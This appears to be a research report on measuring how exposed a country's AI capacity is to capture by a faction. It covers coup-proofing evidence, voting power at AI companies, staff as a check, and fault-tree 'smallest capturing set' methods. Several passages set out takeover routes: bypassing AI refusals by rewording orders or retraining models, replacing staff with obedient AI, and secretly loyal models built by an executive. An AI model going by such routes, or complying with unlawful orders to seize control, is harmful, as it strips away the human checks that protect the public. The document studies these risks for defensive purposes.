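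The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a country has an army of 100,000, plus a presidential guard and a militarised police force of 5,000 each, both stationed in the capital. De Bruin would count two potential counterweights, but the effective number is only 1.2, barely above the 1 for a country with only an army. Moving the guard to a distant border would not change the effective number, although the guard could no longer defend the palace.

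### Fewer successes, but no fewer attempts

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used her data and sixteen case studies to show that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces. She writes in Good Authority that attempts against regimes with three or more security forces failed at nearly twice the rate of attempts against regimes with more consolidated security sectors.

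However, counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Officers tend to resent a new organisation that competes with theirs for money and recruits. The type of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that attempts became more likely after rulers created militias or intelligence services. De Bruin found no significant change after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

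These results may overstate the danger of creating a new force. Rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create a new force, and more likely to face a coup whether or not they do. De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot separate this explanation from an effect of the new force itself.

Whether counterbalancing protects a ruler depends on how many coups are attempted and what share of them succeed. Suppose 35 per cent of attempts fail without counterweights and 65 per cent fail with them. These rates are invented, but they fit her finding that failure is nearly twice as common with counterweights. Attempts would have to become 86 per cent more frequent for successful coups to be as common as they were without counterweights.

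Failed coup attempts can still do great harm. According to De Bruin's book, an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into war. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that divided forces also fight foreign enemies less well.

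### Why some soldiers fight back

Counterbalancing could defeat a coup in two ways. It might stop plotters from coordinating, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Or it might give some soldiers a reason to resist, even if they dislike the president. Members of a presidential guard can expect a new military government to disband them or put them under the army's command.

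De Bruin's evidence favours the second explanation. She examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than coordination problems. Sixteen cases can show that the mechanism exists but are too few to measure how strong it usually is. Coordination may matter more when the plotters are senior officers. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a coup in the Middle East and North Africa depends on whether elite or lower-ranking officers attempt it.

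A force's position can matter more than its size. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) studies what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and the findings suggest that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard. This would explain why a small palace guard can protect a ruler even though it barely changes the effective number.

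### Why other studies find weaker effects

Several studies that use the effective number, including Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), find that dividing security forces gives little or no protection against coups. Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) tests for a curved relationship instead of a linear one, using data for 1975 to 1999. The broadest test, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt's *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016), examines 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries. The table also draws on the summary of Powell's results in Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024).

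| Study | Measure | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Effective number | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number, as a curve | Least likely near two equal organisations | No clear effect |
| Gassebner and colleagues | Effective number, as a straight line | No robust effect | Not tested |
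| De Bruin | Counterbalancing forces | No fewer, and more after a new force | Less likely |

Gassebner and colleagues ran over three million regressions to see whether each proposed cause still mattered when they changed the other variables. The effective number was statistically significant in 1 per cent of the regressions that allowed for differences between regions, and in 26 per cent of those that allowed for differences between countries. Government crises were significant in 97 to 98 per cent of the regressions in both sets.

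This is strong evidence against a large and consistent effect on coup attempts, but it does not rule out a moderate one. In the regional regressions, the margin of error averaged about 0.14 percentage points a month either way. A coup attempt occurred in very roughly 0.4 per cent of months in the data, so the tests could have missed a change of about a third in the risk of an attempt. The researchers warn that a cause may be real even if it fails their test.

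Böhmelt and Pilster found that the risk of a coup attempt falls until a country has about two equally strong organisations, then rises again. A straight line would also miss this pattern, because the fall and the rise can cancel out if some countries lie on each side of that point.

Gassebner and colleagues studied only coup attempts and, like De Bruin, found no reduction in them, so the two results are consistent, as Gutmann, a co-author of that study, points out in a review of De Bruin's book. But De Bruin also finds that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, while the studies based on the effective number find no clear effect on success. The difference in measures is a plausible reason, since the effective number gives little weight to small forces and ignores where they are stationed. Powell's result for paramilitary forces fits this explanation. Gutmann asks for a direct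 comparison of old and new measures on coup success, which would give a better answer.

All these studies compare countries that chose how to divide their forces. Böhmelt and colleagues note that authoritarian regimes face a higher risk of coups and are more likely to counterbalance. They also find that rulers copy other countries with a similar history of coups. Divided forces are therefore most common where the danger was already high, which can make them look less protective than they are.

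### Which agencies have AI of their own?

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a security force is an agency that can run advanced AI for its own purposes without another organisation's approval. De Bruin's four headings suggest what to record about each agency:

- Command: who can set the AI a task or replace the model.
- Staff: how many people have to cooperate before an order takes effect.
- Equipment: which chips and copies of models the agency has, and who could switch them off.
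- Deployment: which networks, weapons and records the AI can reach.

No public register contains this information for the United States, but evidence on four agencies shows how a count would work.

The case for including the Department of Defense is the strongest, because Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude that the department held. If the department holds other companies' models on the same terms, it can keep using them even if a supplier objects.

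The Department of Energy qualifies because of its laboratories. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with roughly the peak speed of an H100. It would need almost eleven months to match the largest known training run, but it could easily run a model that anyone can download. In October 2025 the department announced a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which could match that run in under 90 days.

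The other two cases are weaker. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses Mythos but may not have its own copy. The cyberdefence agency CISA depends on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the company could presumably withdraw that access.

| Agency | Could it keep its AI if a supplier objected? | Whom its head answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Probably, for copies it already has | The president |
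| Department of Energy | Yes, with downloadable models | The president |
| NSA | Unclear | The defense secretary |
| CISA | Probably not, for Mythos | The homeland security secretary |

Two of the four agencies qualify, or three if the NSA has its own copy. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the total is still two if agencies under one secretary count as a single actor. All four agencies ultimately answer to the president, whose ban on Anthropic's technology covered every federal agency, so the count may be one against a faction led from the White House.

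Suppliers should be counted separately from agencies, and the count should record both who made each model and who runs it. Two agencies that use the same model could both be vulnerable to a hidden loyalty in it, even if their heads are rivals. But if each agency runs its own copy, an outsider can't shut them both down just by cutting off one service.

### A counterweight to whom?

Under De Bruin's rule, the NSA would not be a counterweight to the US military, because it belongs to the same department and a serving general or admiral normally runs it. The Energy Department is outside the military chain of command, but its laboratories have no troops to defend the White House. Their AI might help detect a cyberattack or expose a compromised model. That would check some plots, but it differs from the armed resistance in De Bruin's cases.

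The evidence on coups applies best to a faction that starts inside one agency, such as a group of officers who gain control of the military's AI. Other agencies would have a reason to resist, because the faction, if it won, might take over their work or dismiss their leaders. An agency with its own AI would be better able to resist.

This evidence applies much less well when the head of government leads the faction, because counterbalancing is meant to protect the ruler. A presidential guard that would stop the army from removing a president may also help that president stay in office illegally. In *6+1 Questions*, a 2021 interview, De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups, not attempts by leaders to seize more power. The book also concentrates on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States.

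Divided security forces sometimes fail to protect a ruler. In Tunisia, President Ben Ali had favoured the police over the army for years. When mass protests broke out in 2010, army officers would not use force against civilians to keep him in power. The police could not suppress the protests alone, and the regime collapsed. In Good Authority, De Bruin cites research suggesting that counterbalancing generally makes soldiers more likely to defect or stand aside during mass protests, partly because they resent losing resources to rival forces.

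Ben Ali fell because he needed more people than the police could provide. With AI that could watch the population and direct a small force effectively, the police might have managed without the army. The army's officers would still have refused, but it would have mattered less.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

In De Bruin's cases, resistance came from soldiers who expected to lose from a coup. An AI system has no career or pension to protect. If AI takes over the work of a guard unit or an intelligence office, only the people who control the AI will still have an incentive to resist, and there may be very few of them.

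Suppose a faction needs three agencies to carry out an unlawful order. In each agency, 20 people have to cooperate, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop that agency. If AI replaces everyone except one commander in each agency, the chance that all three agencies comply rises from 0.2 to 73 per cent, although the number of agencies has not changed.

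AI could also refuse the order, and in the last two rows of the table a model has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. All the figures are invented, and people are assumed to decide independently of one another.

| Who carries out the order in each agency | One agency complies | All three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 12% | 0.2% |
| One commander with AI that always obeys | 90% | 73% |
| One commander with AI that may refuse, a different model in each agency | 45% | 9% |
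| One commander with AI that may refuse, the same model in all three | 45% | 36% |

The calculation overstates the protection that people provide, because soldiers' decisions are not independent. Soldiers watch one another and often join whichever side they expect to win. But the same figures show why shared suppliers matter. If the agencies use the same model and it either accepts or rejects the order everywhere, they are four times as likely to comply together as they would be with different models.

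An AI's refusal may also be easier to overcome than a person's. A commander can reword the order and give it to a fresh copy of the model, which may not remember the earlier attempt. If the agency controls the copy, it might retrain the model or replace it with one that obeys. Dismissing an officer also takes effort, and the officer can warn others.

AI would make coordination easier for plotters too. If a faction has to recruit only one commander in each agency instead of 20 people, far fewer people could betray it. Agencies could offset this by using AI to look for plots, unless the faction also controls those systems.

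People still operate most weapons and carry out arrests, so they can refuse orders even where AI does the analysis. An agency's AI capacity is therefore a poor measure of its independence. Anyone counting agencies should also record how many people an order has to pass through in each one, and update that number whenever the agency automates part of the work.

One advantage of AI refusal for measurement is that researchers can test it in advance. They could give each agency's model the same set of unlawful orders, in many different wordings, and record which ones it rejects. If the models tend to fail to reject the same orders, the agencies are less independent than they appear on an organisation chart. The tests would have to use the versions that the agencies run, because a public version may have different safeguards.

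## Individuals as the unit: who commands inside each organisation

A company or agency acts as one only because its people carry out orders, so a faction may gain control of all its AI by winning over a few of them. One way to measure this vulnerability is to find the smallest group of people whose agreement is enough to change what the organisation's AI does, for whom, or under which restrictions.

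Different people may control an organisation through formal votes, executive command and technical access. Those with the votes choose the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Executives decide what the staff and chips work on from day to day. People with technical access can alter a model, start a training run or use a version without safeguards. A faction needs only one of these routes to work, so the measure is the smallest number of people needed for any one of them.

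Suppose retraining a model at an AI developer requires an order from one of two executives, a run started by one of 30 engineers, and approval from one of five security staff. The smallest group that can retrain the model is three people. That falls to two if an executive also has an engineer's login, and to one if approval is also automated.

The number of such sets matters as well as their size. If each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing, there is about a 7 per cent chance that at least one trio exists in which everyone is willing. With only one person in each role, the smallest set is still three people, but the chance is 0.1 per cent. Searching for willing people is risky for the faction, though, since anyone it approaches could report it.

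### Voting power is not the same as votes

Two indices measure how often a voter can decide the result. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the first in 1954. If voters join a proposal one by one, the voter whose support gives it a majority is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

The lawyer John Banzhaf published the other in 1965. For each voter, it counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that voter left, then divides this count by the sum of all voters' counts. Banzhaf applied it to the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A majority was 58. Any two of the three largest members could reach it together, but one of them could not reach it even with all three smaller members. The member with 21 votes, 18 per cent of the total, could therefore never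 change a result.

If one person has 50.1 per cent of a company's votes and 499 others have 0.1 per cent each, its ownership looks dispersed, with 500 shareholders and an effective number of four. But both indices give the largest holder a power of 1 and everyone else 0.

The indices can disagree when nobody has a majority. If one holder has 40 per cent and 60 others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 1,660, below the antitrust mark. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the large holder 0.66, but the Banzhaf index gives almost 1. The Banzhaf index in effect assumes that every other holder votes by coin toss, and 60 coin tosses nearly always split evenly enough for the 40 per cent holder to decide the vote. If small shareholders tend to vote together against the large holder, the Banzhaf index overstates that holder's power.

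### Who holds the votes at five companies

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta by value but has about 61 per cent of the votes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. He can elect the whole board, and in October 2026 he used his votes to approve a new class of non-voting shares, which will let him sell part of his stake without losing control. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, lists seven consenting owners, all Zuckerberg holding companies, which together have 56.1 per cent of the votes. No other shareholder had to agree, and Meta held no meeting.

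A committee of independent directors had negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg. It first offered new shares only if California's proposed wealth tax became law, but he wanted more and got it. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that pension funds and other investors have since sued in Delaware to stop the plan. Directors and courts can therefore still constrain a person with all the voting power, but other shareholders can't outvote him.

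Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect most of the board. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of those shares. A letter from investors, quoted by Fortune (2026), put his share of the total vote at 79 per cent. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave 85.1 per cent before the listing and 88.4 per cent after it. These differences do not affect the voting-power indices, which are 1 for any share above half.

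According to Alphabet's proxy statements up to 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each had roughly a quarter of the votes at Alphabet, its parent company, and just over half together. If they had 27 and 25 per cent and voted independently, with the rest spread among many small holders, they would have only half of the voting power between them on the Shapley-Shubik index. If they always voted together, they would have all of it. An analyst can't use the index to determine which assumption is right.

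When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, received about 26 per cent of the shares, but it appoints every director of the company. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. There were eight of them at the end of 2025, so five made a majority.

### Anthropic's two centres of control

Anthropic's seven co-founders control different decisions from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote through a single share with no claim on profits. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

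Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote their share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If each founder voted by coin toss, each would be decisive 31 per cent of the time, when the other six split evenly. If two founders always voted together, the pair would be decisive 62.5 per cent of the time, and each of the other five 25 per cent.

If no majority of Anthropic's founders agrees, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could presumably direct its vote.

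Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could replace most of the board, which could then replace the chief executive. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The commentary also warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1 per cent as if both were shares of one vote. A voting-power index therefore needs a separate calculation for each kind of decision.

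Anthropic's employees also get a class of shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The prospectus limits it to certain matters, so the shares give staff no general power to overrule the founders or the trust.

| Company | Who controls general shareholder votes | Fewest people who can choose most directors | Could others dismiss the chief executive? |
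|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 | Only until he replaced the board |
| SpaceX | Musk | 1 | No |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Any four of seven founders | 3 trustees, if a majority decides | Yes |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, for choosing directors | 5 Foundation directors, end of 2025 | Yes |

Counting people can change which companies a faction would target. If it needed half of the five developers' computing power, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be enough, but it would take seven people to choose both boards. Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet together had 52 per cent, and it would take only four people to choose their boards. These counts describe formal power and are not evidence that any of these people would join a faction.

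Electing directors is also slower than giving orders as an executive, and it leaves public records. If each chief executive could redirect the company's AI without anyone else's approval, the heads of OpenAI and Google could together direct more than half of the computing power. If other people found out, the formal vote would matter again, because they could then dismiss an executive who doesn't also control the board.

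The people who hold the votes can change without a takeover. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Anthropic's founders can name confidential, ranked successors. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) note in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that control of SpaceX would presumably pass to Musk's heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not identify. An analyst who lists the current holders therefore cannot identify who will succeed them.

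### When OpenAI's staff overturned its board

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder could overrule the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

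The board's vote had formally settled the matter. Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of those four directors.

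The staff's threat was credible because almost all of them joined it and they could move to Microsoft, which had the chips they needed for their work and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. A few dozen people leaving for a company without computing power would have had much less effect. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

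The crisis is good evidence that a board's formal power can fail when staff and a major investor both oppose it. But the staff were defending a chief executive against his directors, so it is weak evidence that staff would stop one from misusing AI. A board may find it harder to remove a leader if his staff admire him or would lose money if he left.

The reversal took about five days, and everybody knew what had happened. A faction that needed a model for only a few hours, or that kept its use secret, would face no such reversal. For each set of people who can give an order, an analyst should therefore record who could reverse the order, how quickly, and how they would learn of it.

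### Staff as a check in 2026

Staff can refuse work, warn outsiders or leave. As far as outsiders can tell, staff in 2026 talked about doing each of these more often than they did it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

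These resignations drew public attention but did not stop either company's work. They also removed two people who might have refused an improper order later. Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urges others to leave too. If they left a few at a time, the remaining staff would be less likely to object. A mass departure could be much more effective. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO after most of the staff threatened to quit over his firing.

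Mills reported dissent inside both companies in November over whether their strongest models were safe to release. That dissent may have had more effect. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. But the employees were worried about unsafe models, not about a faction taking control.

Staff can refuse to do only the work that still needs them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. These rates cover only tasks that staff chose to delegate, so they don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does.

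The differences between tasks are more informative. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A strike by staff could therefore still disrupt the service. But agents already do fairly well at monitoring training runs, and people who do that work are well placed to notice an attempt to give a model a hidden loyalty. If a company stops assigning people to it, fewer of them will be able to notice such an attempt, even if the company keeps the same number of employees.

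Davidson and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Those systems then build later ones with the same loyalty, and no other person knows. In that case the smallest set is one person, however many people still work in sales or customer support.

According to its figures, OpenAI had not reached that point in October 2026, because agents still failed at about half of these fairly short tasks. Their success rate had doubled in seven months, though, so a count of indispensable staff would soon be out of date.

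### Measuring personal rule in governments

Political scientists have long measured how far a ruler commands without needing colleagues' consent. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the best-known index for *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), which covers dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. For each year, they recorded eight signs of personal power:

- The ruler personally controls the security apparatus.
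- The ruler creates paramilitary forces loyal to him.
- He decides who gets high office.
- He promotes officers for loyalty.
- He purges officers without a fair trial.
- He creates a new ruling party.
- He chooses the party's leadership committee.
- That committee approves whatever he decides.

They did not simply add up the signs. They used an item response model, a method developed for exams, in which some questions are harder than others. Each regime has a hidden level of personalism, *θ*, and the chance of observing sign *j* is

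P(sign *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ* − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *b*ⱼ is the level at which a regime has a 50 per cent chance of showing the sign, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the sign separates more personal regimes from less personal ones. With invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, a regime at level 0 shows the sign 12 per cent of the time and a regime at level 2 shows it 88 per cent of the time. The model finds the levels that best fit all eight signs, and the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

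John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Wright found in *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (2022) that as a dictator gathers personal power, coups become less likely but assassination attempts more likely. Officers who owe their posts to one man find it harder to organise against him. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in 2014 that personal dictatorships were less likely than other kinds to give way to democracy when they collapsed.

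Fewer coups do not protect against a faction led by the ruler, and evidence on elected leaders is more relevant to that risk. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright measured how far ruling parties in democracies depended on their leaders, using signs visible before the leader took office, such as whether the leader had founded the party. Democracies were more likely to erode or break down when the ruling party depended heavily on its leader, because its members had little reason or ability to restrain the person they owed their careers to. Leaders may also find it easier to build personal parties where democracy is already weak, so some of the link may not be causal.

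The original index doesn't cover democracies, so it has no score for the United States. Its method would still suit AI. An analyst could record whether one person appoints those who control access to an agency's models, can dismiss them without giving a reason, and can bypass the official who approves new uses. The same signs would apply to a company. Researchers would need many cases with known outcomes before they could say which signs predict misuse, and so far they have almost none.

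An official score for personalism would also fail to measure how few people a ruler needs once AI replaces soldiers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Checking that rule would require a list of who can command which systems, and a personalism index doesn't contain one.

### What outsiders cannot see

Company filings report voting power to a tenth of a per cent, but votes are only one of the three layers of control. Outsiders know much less about executive command and almost nothing about technical access. They know least about unreleased models.

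To fill the gap, an auditor would need to find out:

- how many people can use the strongest unreleased model without its usual safeguards
- who can start a training run or change a model's instructions, and whether someone who doesn't report to them must approve
- whether logs include senior executives' requests, who reads them and who can delete them
- how many AI agents can act with one person's permissions.

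A written policy would not settle these points, because a company may require two approvals but let one administrator create both accounts, or let a chief executive dismiss the second approver. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds even against senior executives. An auditor could test this security by having an executive try to make a harmless but forbidden change, and counting the people who had to agree before it took effect. The test should include emergency procedures, because companies often relax approval requirements when a system fails.

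Without such tests, an outsider can only record the number of people with technical access at each of the five developers as at least one, with no known upper limit.

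## Combining the measures into one estimate of exposure to capture

A country can look safe by most separate measures and still have one company or person through which a faction could take control of most of its AI. To find such weak points, an analyst has to combine the measures of shares, links, vetoes and chains of command. Engineers use a similar approach for power stations and aircraft, which can fail despite having many backups if a particular set of two or three components fails together.

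### How engineers find weak combinations

Their standard tool is fault tree analysis, which Bell Labs introduced in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. The analyst starts with the failure to be prevented and works down to the component failures that could cause it. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs fail, an OR gate if any input fails, and a voting gate if at least *k* of its *N* inputs fail.

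*Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, uses the example of a computer with two processors, three memory units, one power supply and one bus, the channel that connects its parts. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together bring down the system, all of which are needed to do so. The computer has six: the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors, and each of the three possible pairs of memory units. Adding a third processor would not prevent a power supply failure from bringing down the computer.

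The same tree also shows which groups of components keep the system running as long as none of them fails. Such a group is called a minimal path set if it, too, contains no unnecessary components.

The analyst has to define the failure precisely. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends modelling failure instead of success partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure. For AI, the failure could be that a faction gains the ability to direct at least 60 per cent of national AI capacity for a month, and nobody can stop it. The analyst would need a separate fault tree for a plan to seize control that needs only one strong model. Engineers drew three trees for the Minuteman missile, one for each kind of accident they feared.

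### From components to controllers

In a fault tree for AI, the capture of a controller takes the place of a component's failure. An analyst could build one in five steps:

1. List the country's AI capacity in blocks, with each block's share of the total.
2. For each block, list the controllers, meaning the people or organisations that can direct it, and note which of them have to act together.
3. Add the links. If one actor can direct another's systems, a faction that captures the first gains both.
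4. List those who can refuse. A refusal is effective only if it comes in time and the faction can't replace, bypass or overrule whoever refuses. Otherwise, leave that actor out.
5. Search for the sets of controllers that would give the faction the stated share with no effective refusal left. The one with the fewest members is the smallest capturing set.

An actor that can only cut off another's computing power belongs in step 4, not step 3.

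The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of controllers. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that engineers often look only for small sets, because many components rarely fail at the same time. Looking only for small sets makes even more sense here, because a faction can choose its targets rather than rely on chance, and every extra person it has to win over might expose the plot.

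### Two invented countries

Country A has five firms, each with 20 per cent of national AI capacity. All five rent their chips from one provider, which can direct whatever runs on its machines. Country B has two firms with 50 per cent each. They have separate owners and their own data centres, so no outsider can direct either of them.

The HHI is 2,000 in A and 5,000 in B, so A looks safer by that measure. B looks safer by the smallest capturing set, because a faction that needs 60 per cent has to capture both firms in B but only the provider in A. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) similarly criticises the concentration measures that researchers use for blockchains, because they record each participant's share but not how the participants depend on one another.

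The faction could also ignore A's provider and capture any three firms, so the size of the smallest set doesn't measure the whole risk. The table uses the invented figure from earlier, a 10 per cent chance of capture for each firm and for the provider, and assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Share the faction needs | Smallest set in A | Smallest set in B | Chance of capture in A | The same if A's provider could direct nothing | Chance of capture in B |
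|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 47% | 41% | 19% |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 17% | 8% | 19% |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 11% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.05% | 1% |

B is much safer at 60 and 80 per cent. At 40 per cent, capturing one actor is enough in either country, but A is slightly safer because only its provider can deliver that much alone, while either of B's firms can. At 20 per cent, B is safer again because capturing any one of six actors is enough in A.

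The results also depend on how often a faction that holds the provider can direct all five firms, since encryption might keep the provider out of its tenants' systems. At the 60 per cent threshold, the chance of capture in A is 1.8 per cent if the faction succeeds one time in ten and 5.8 per cent if it succeeds half the time. A is riskier than B if the faction succeeds more than about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the faction always succeeded, the provider would have to be about 70 times harder to capture than a firm for the two countries to be equally safe.

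An effective veto can change the estimate as much as a weak link can. Suppose the provider can't direct its tenants' systems without the approval of an outside key-holder, whom it can't replace. The smallest capturing set in A then grows to two members. If the key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the country's risk falls from 11 to 1.8 per cent.

Counting people can reverse the ranking again. Suppose it takes three of the provider's staff to direct the tenants' systems, and none of the three reports to another. Suppose also that every firm in both countries obeys its chief executive. The smallest capturing set then has three people in A and two in B. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the risk is about 1 per cent in both countries.

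### One score or several measures?

The simplest way to combine the measures would be to score each from 0 to 1 and average the scores. For dispersal, the score could be 1 minus HHI/10,000, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.5. For independence, it could be the share of capacity that no outsider can direct, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. With equal weights, A scores 0.40 and B 0.75, so B looks safer.

Suppose the index also included three more measures of dispersal, such as 1 minus the largest firm's share, and each gave 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The five measures would still have equal weight, but dispersal would now make up four-fifths of the index. A would score 0.64 and B 0.60. Adding more measures of the same thing would make A look safer than B, although one actor could still take control of all of A's AI.

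The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, warns about this kind of double counting and notes that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence for any choice of weights. Averaging also lets a strong result on one measure offset a weak one on another, which is a serious flaw here because a faction would target the weak point.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, reduces this problem but does not remove it. With the same weights, A's independence score of 0 brings its combined score to 0. But if A's provider could direct only 80 per cent of capacity, A's independence score would rise to 0.2, and A would score 0.61 overall against B's 0.57. A would look safer even though its provider alone could still give a faction more than the 60 per cent it needs.

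Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows this with an invented index of university staff that averages three unrelated measures. One measure has seven times the variance of each of the others, and it accounts for 78 per cent of the variance in the index. A national AI index would have the same problem if countries differed a lot in HHI but very little in recorded vetoes.

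*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) proposes agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component, then checking whether a ranking holds throughout that range. In the index with two scores, B ranks as safer unless dispersal has more than 77 per cent of the weight. If experts agreed that dispersal should have between 40 and 60 per cent, that ranking would be robust.

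The economist Martin Ravallion is more sceptical. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), he uses "mashup" for an index whose producer can freely choose the components and weights because theory gives little guidance. He doubts that such indices add much to a dashboard, which reports the components separately. The United Nations' expert group on alternatives to gross domestic product published a dashboard in 2026 without combining it into one index. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) then compared 13 ways of combining measures of well-being. The choice of method changed countries' rankings significantly, and no method met all the conditions they set.

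The smallest capturing set is also a single number, but it needs no weights. It follows from an explicit account of how capture would happen, and critics can dispute each link or veto in that account. It still depends on the threshold, so the best format is probably a small table like this one:

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| HHI, by firm | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Smallest capturing set at 40%, 60% and 80% | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
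| Number of sets of that size | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Fewest actors that can stop capture at 60% by holding out | 4 | 1 |
| Largest share that one outsider can direct | 100% | 0% |

The fourth row gives the size of the smallest path set. This is one in B, where either firm can stop the faction alone, and four in A, where the provider and three of the five firms all have to hold out. A real table would also need a row for capacity whose controllers are unknown, and a version that counts people instead of organisations.

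### Testing the measure without a coup

Nobody has recorded an AI-enabled coup, so researchers can't check any of these numbers against a real case. They could still test parts of the method in three ways.

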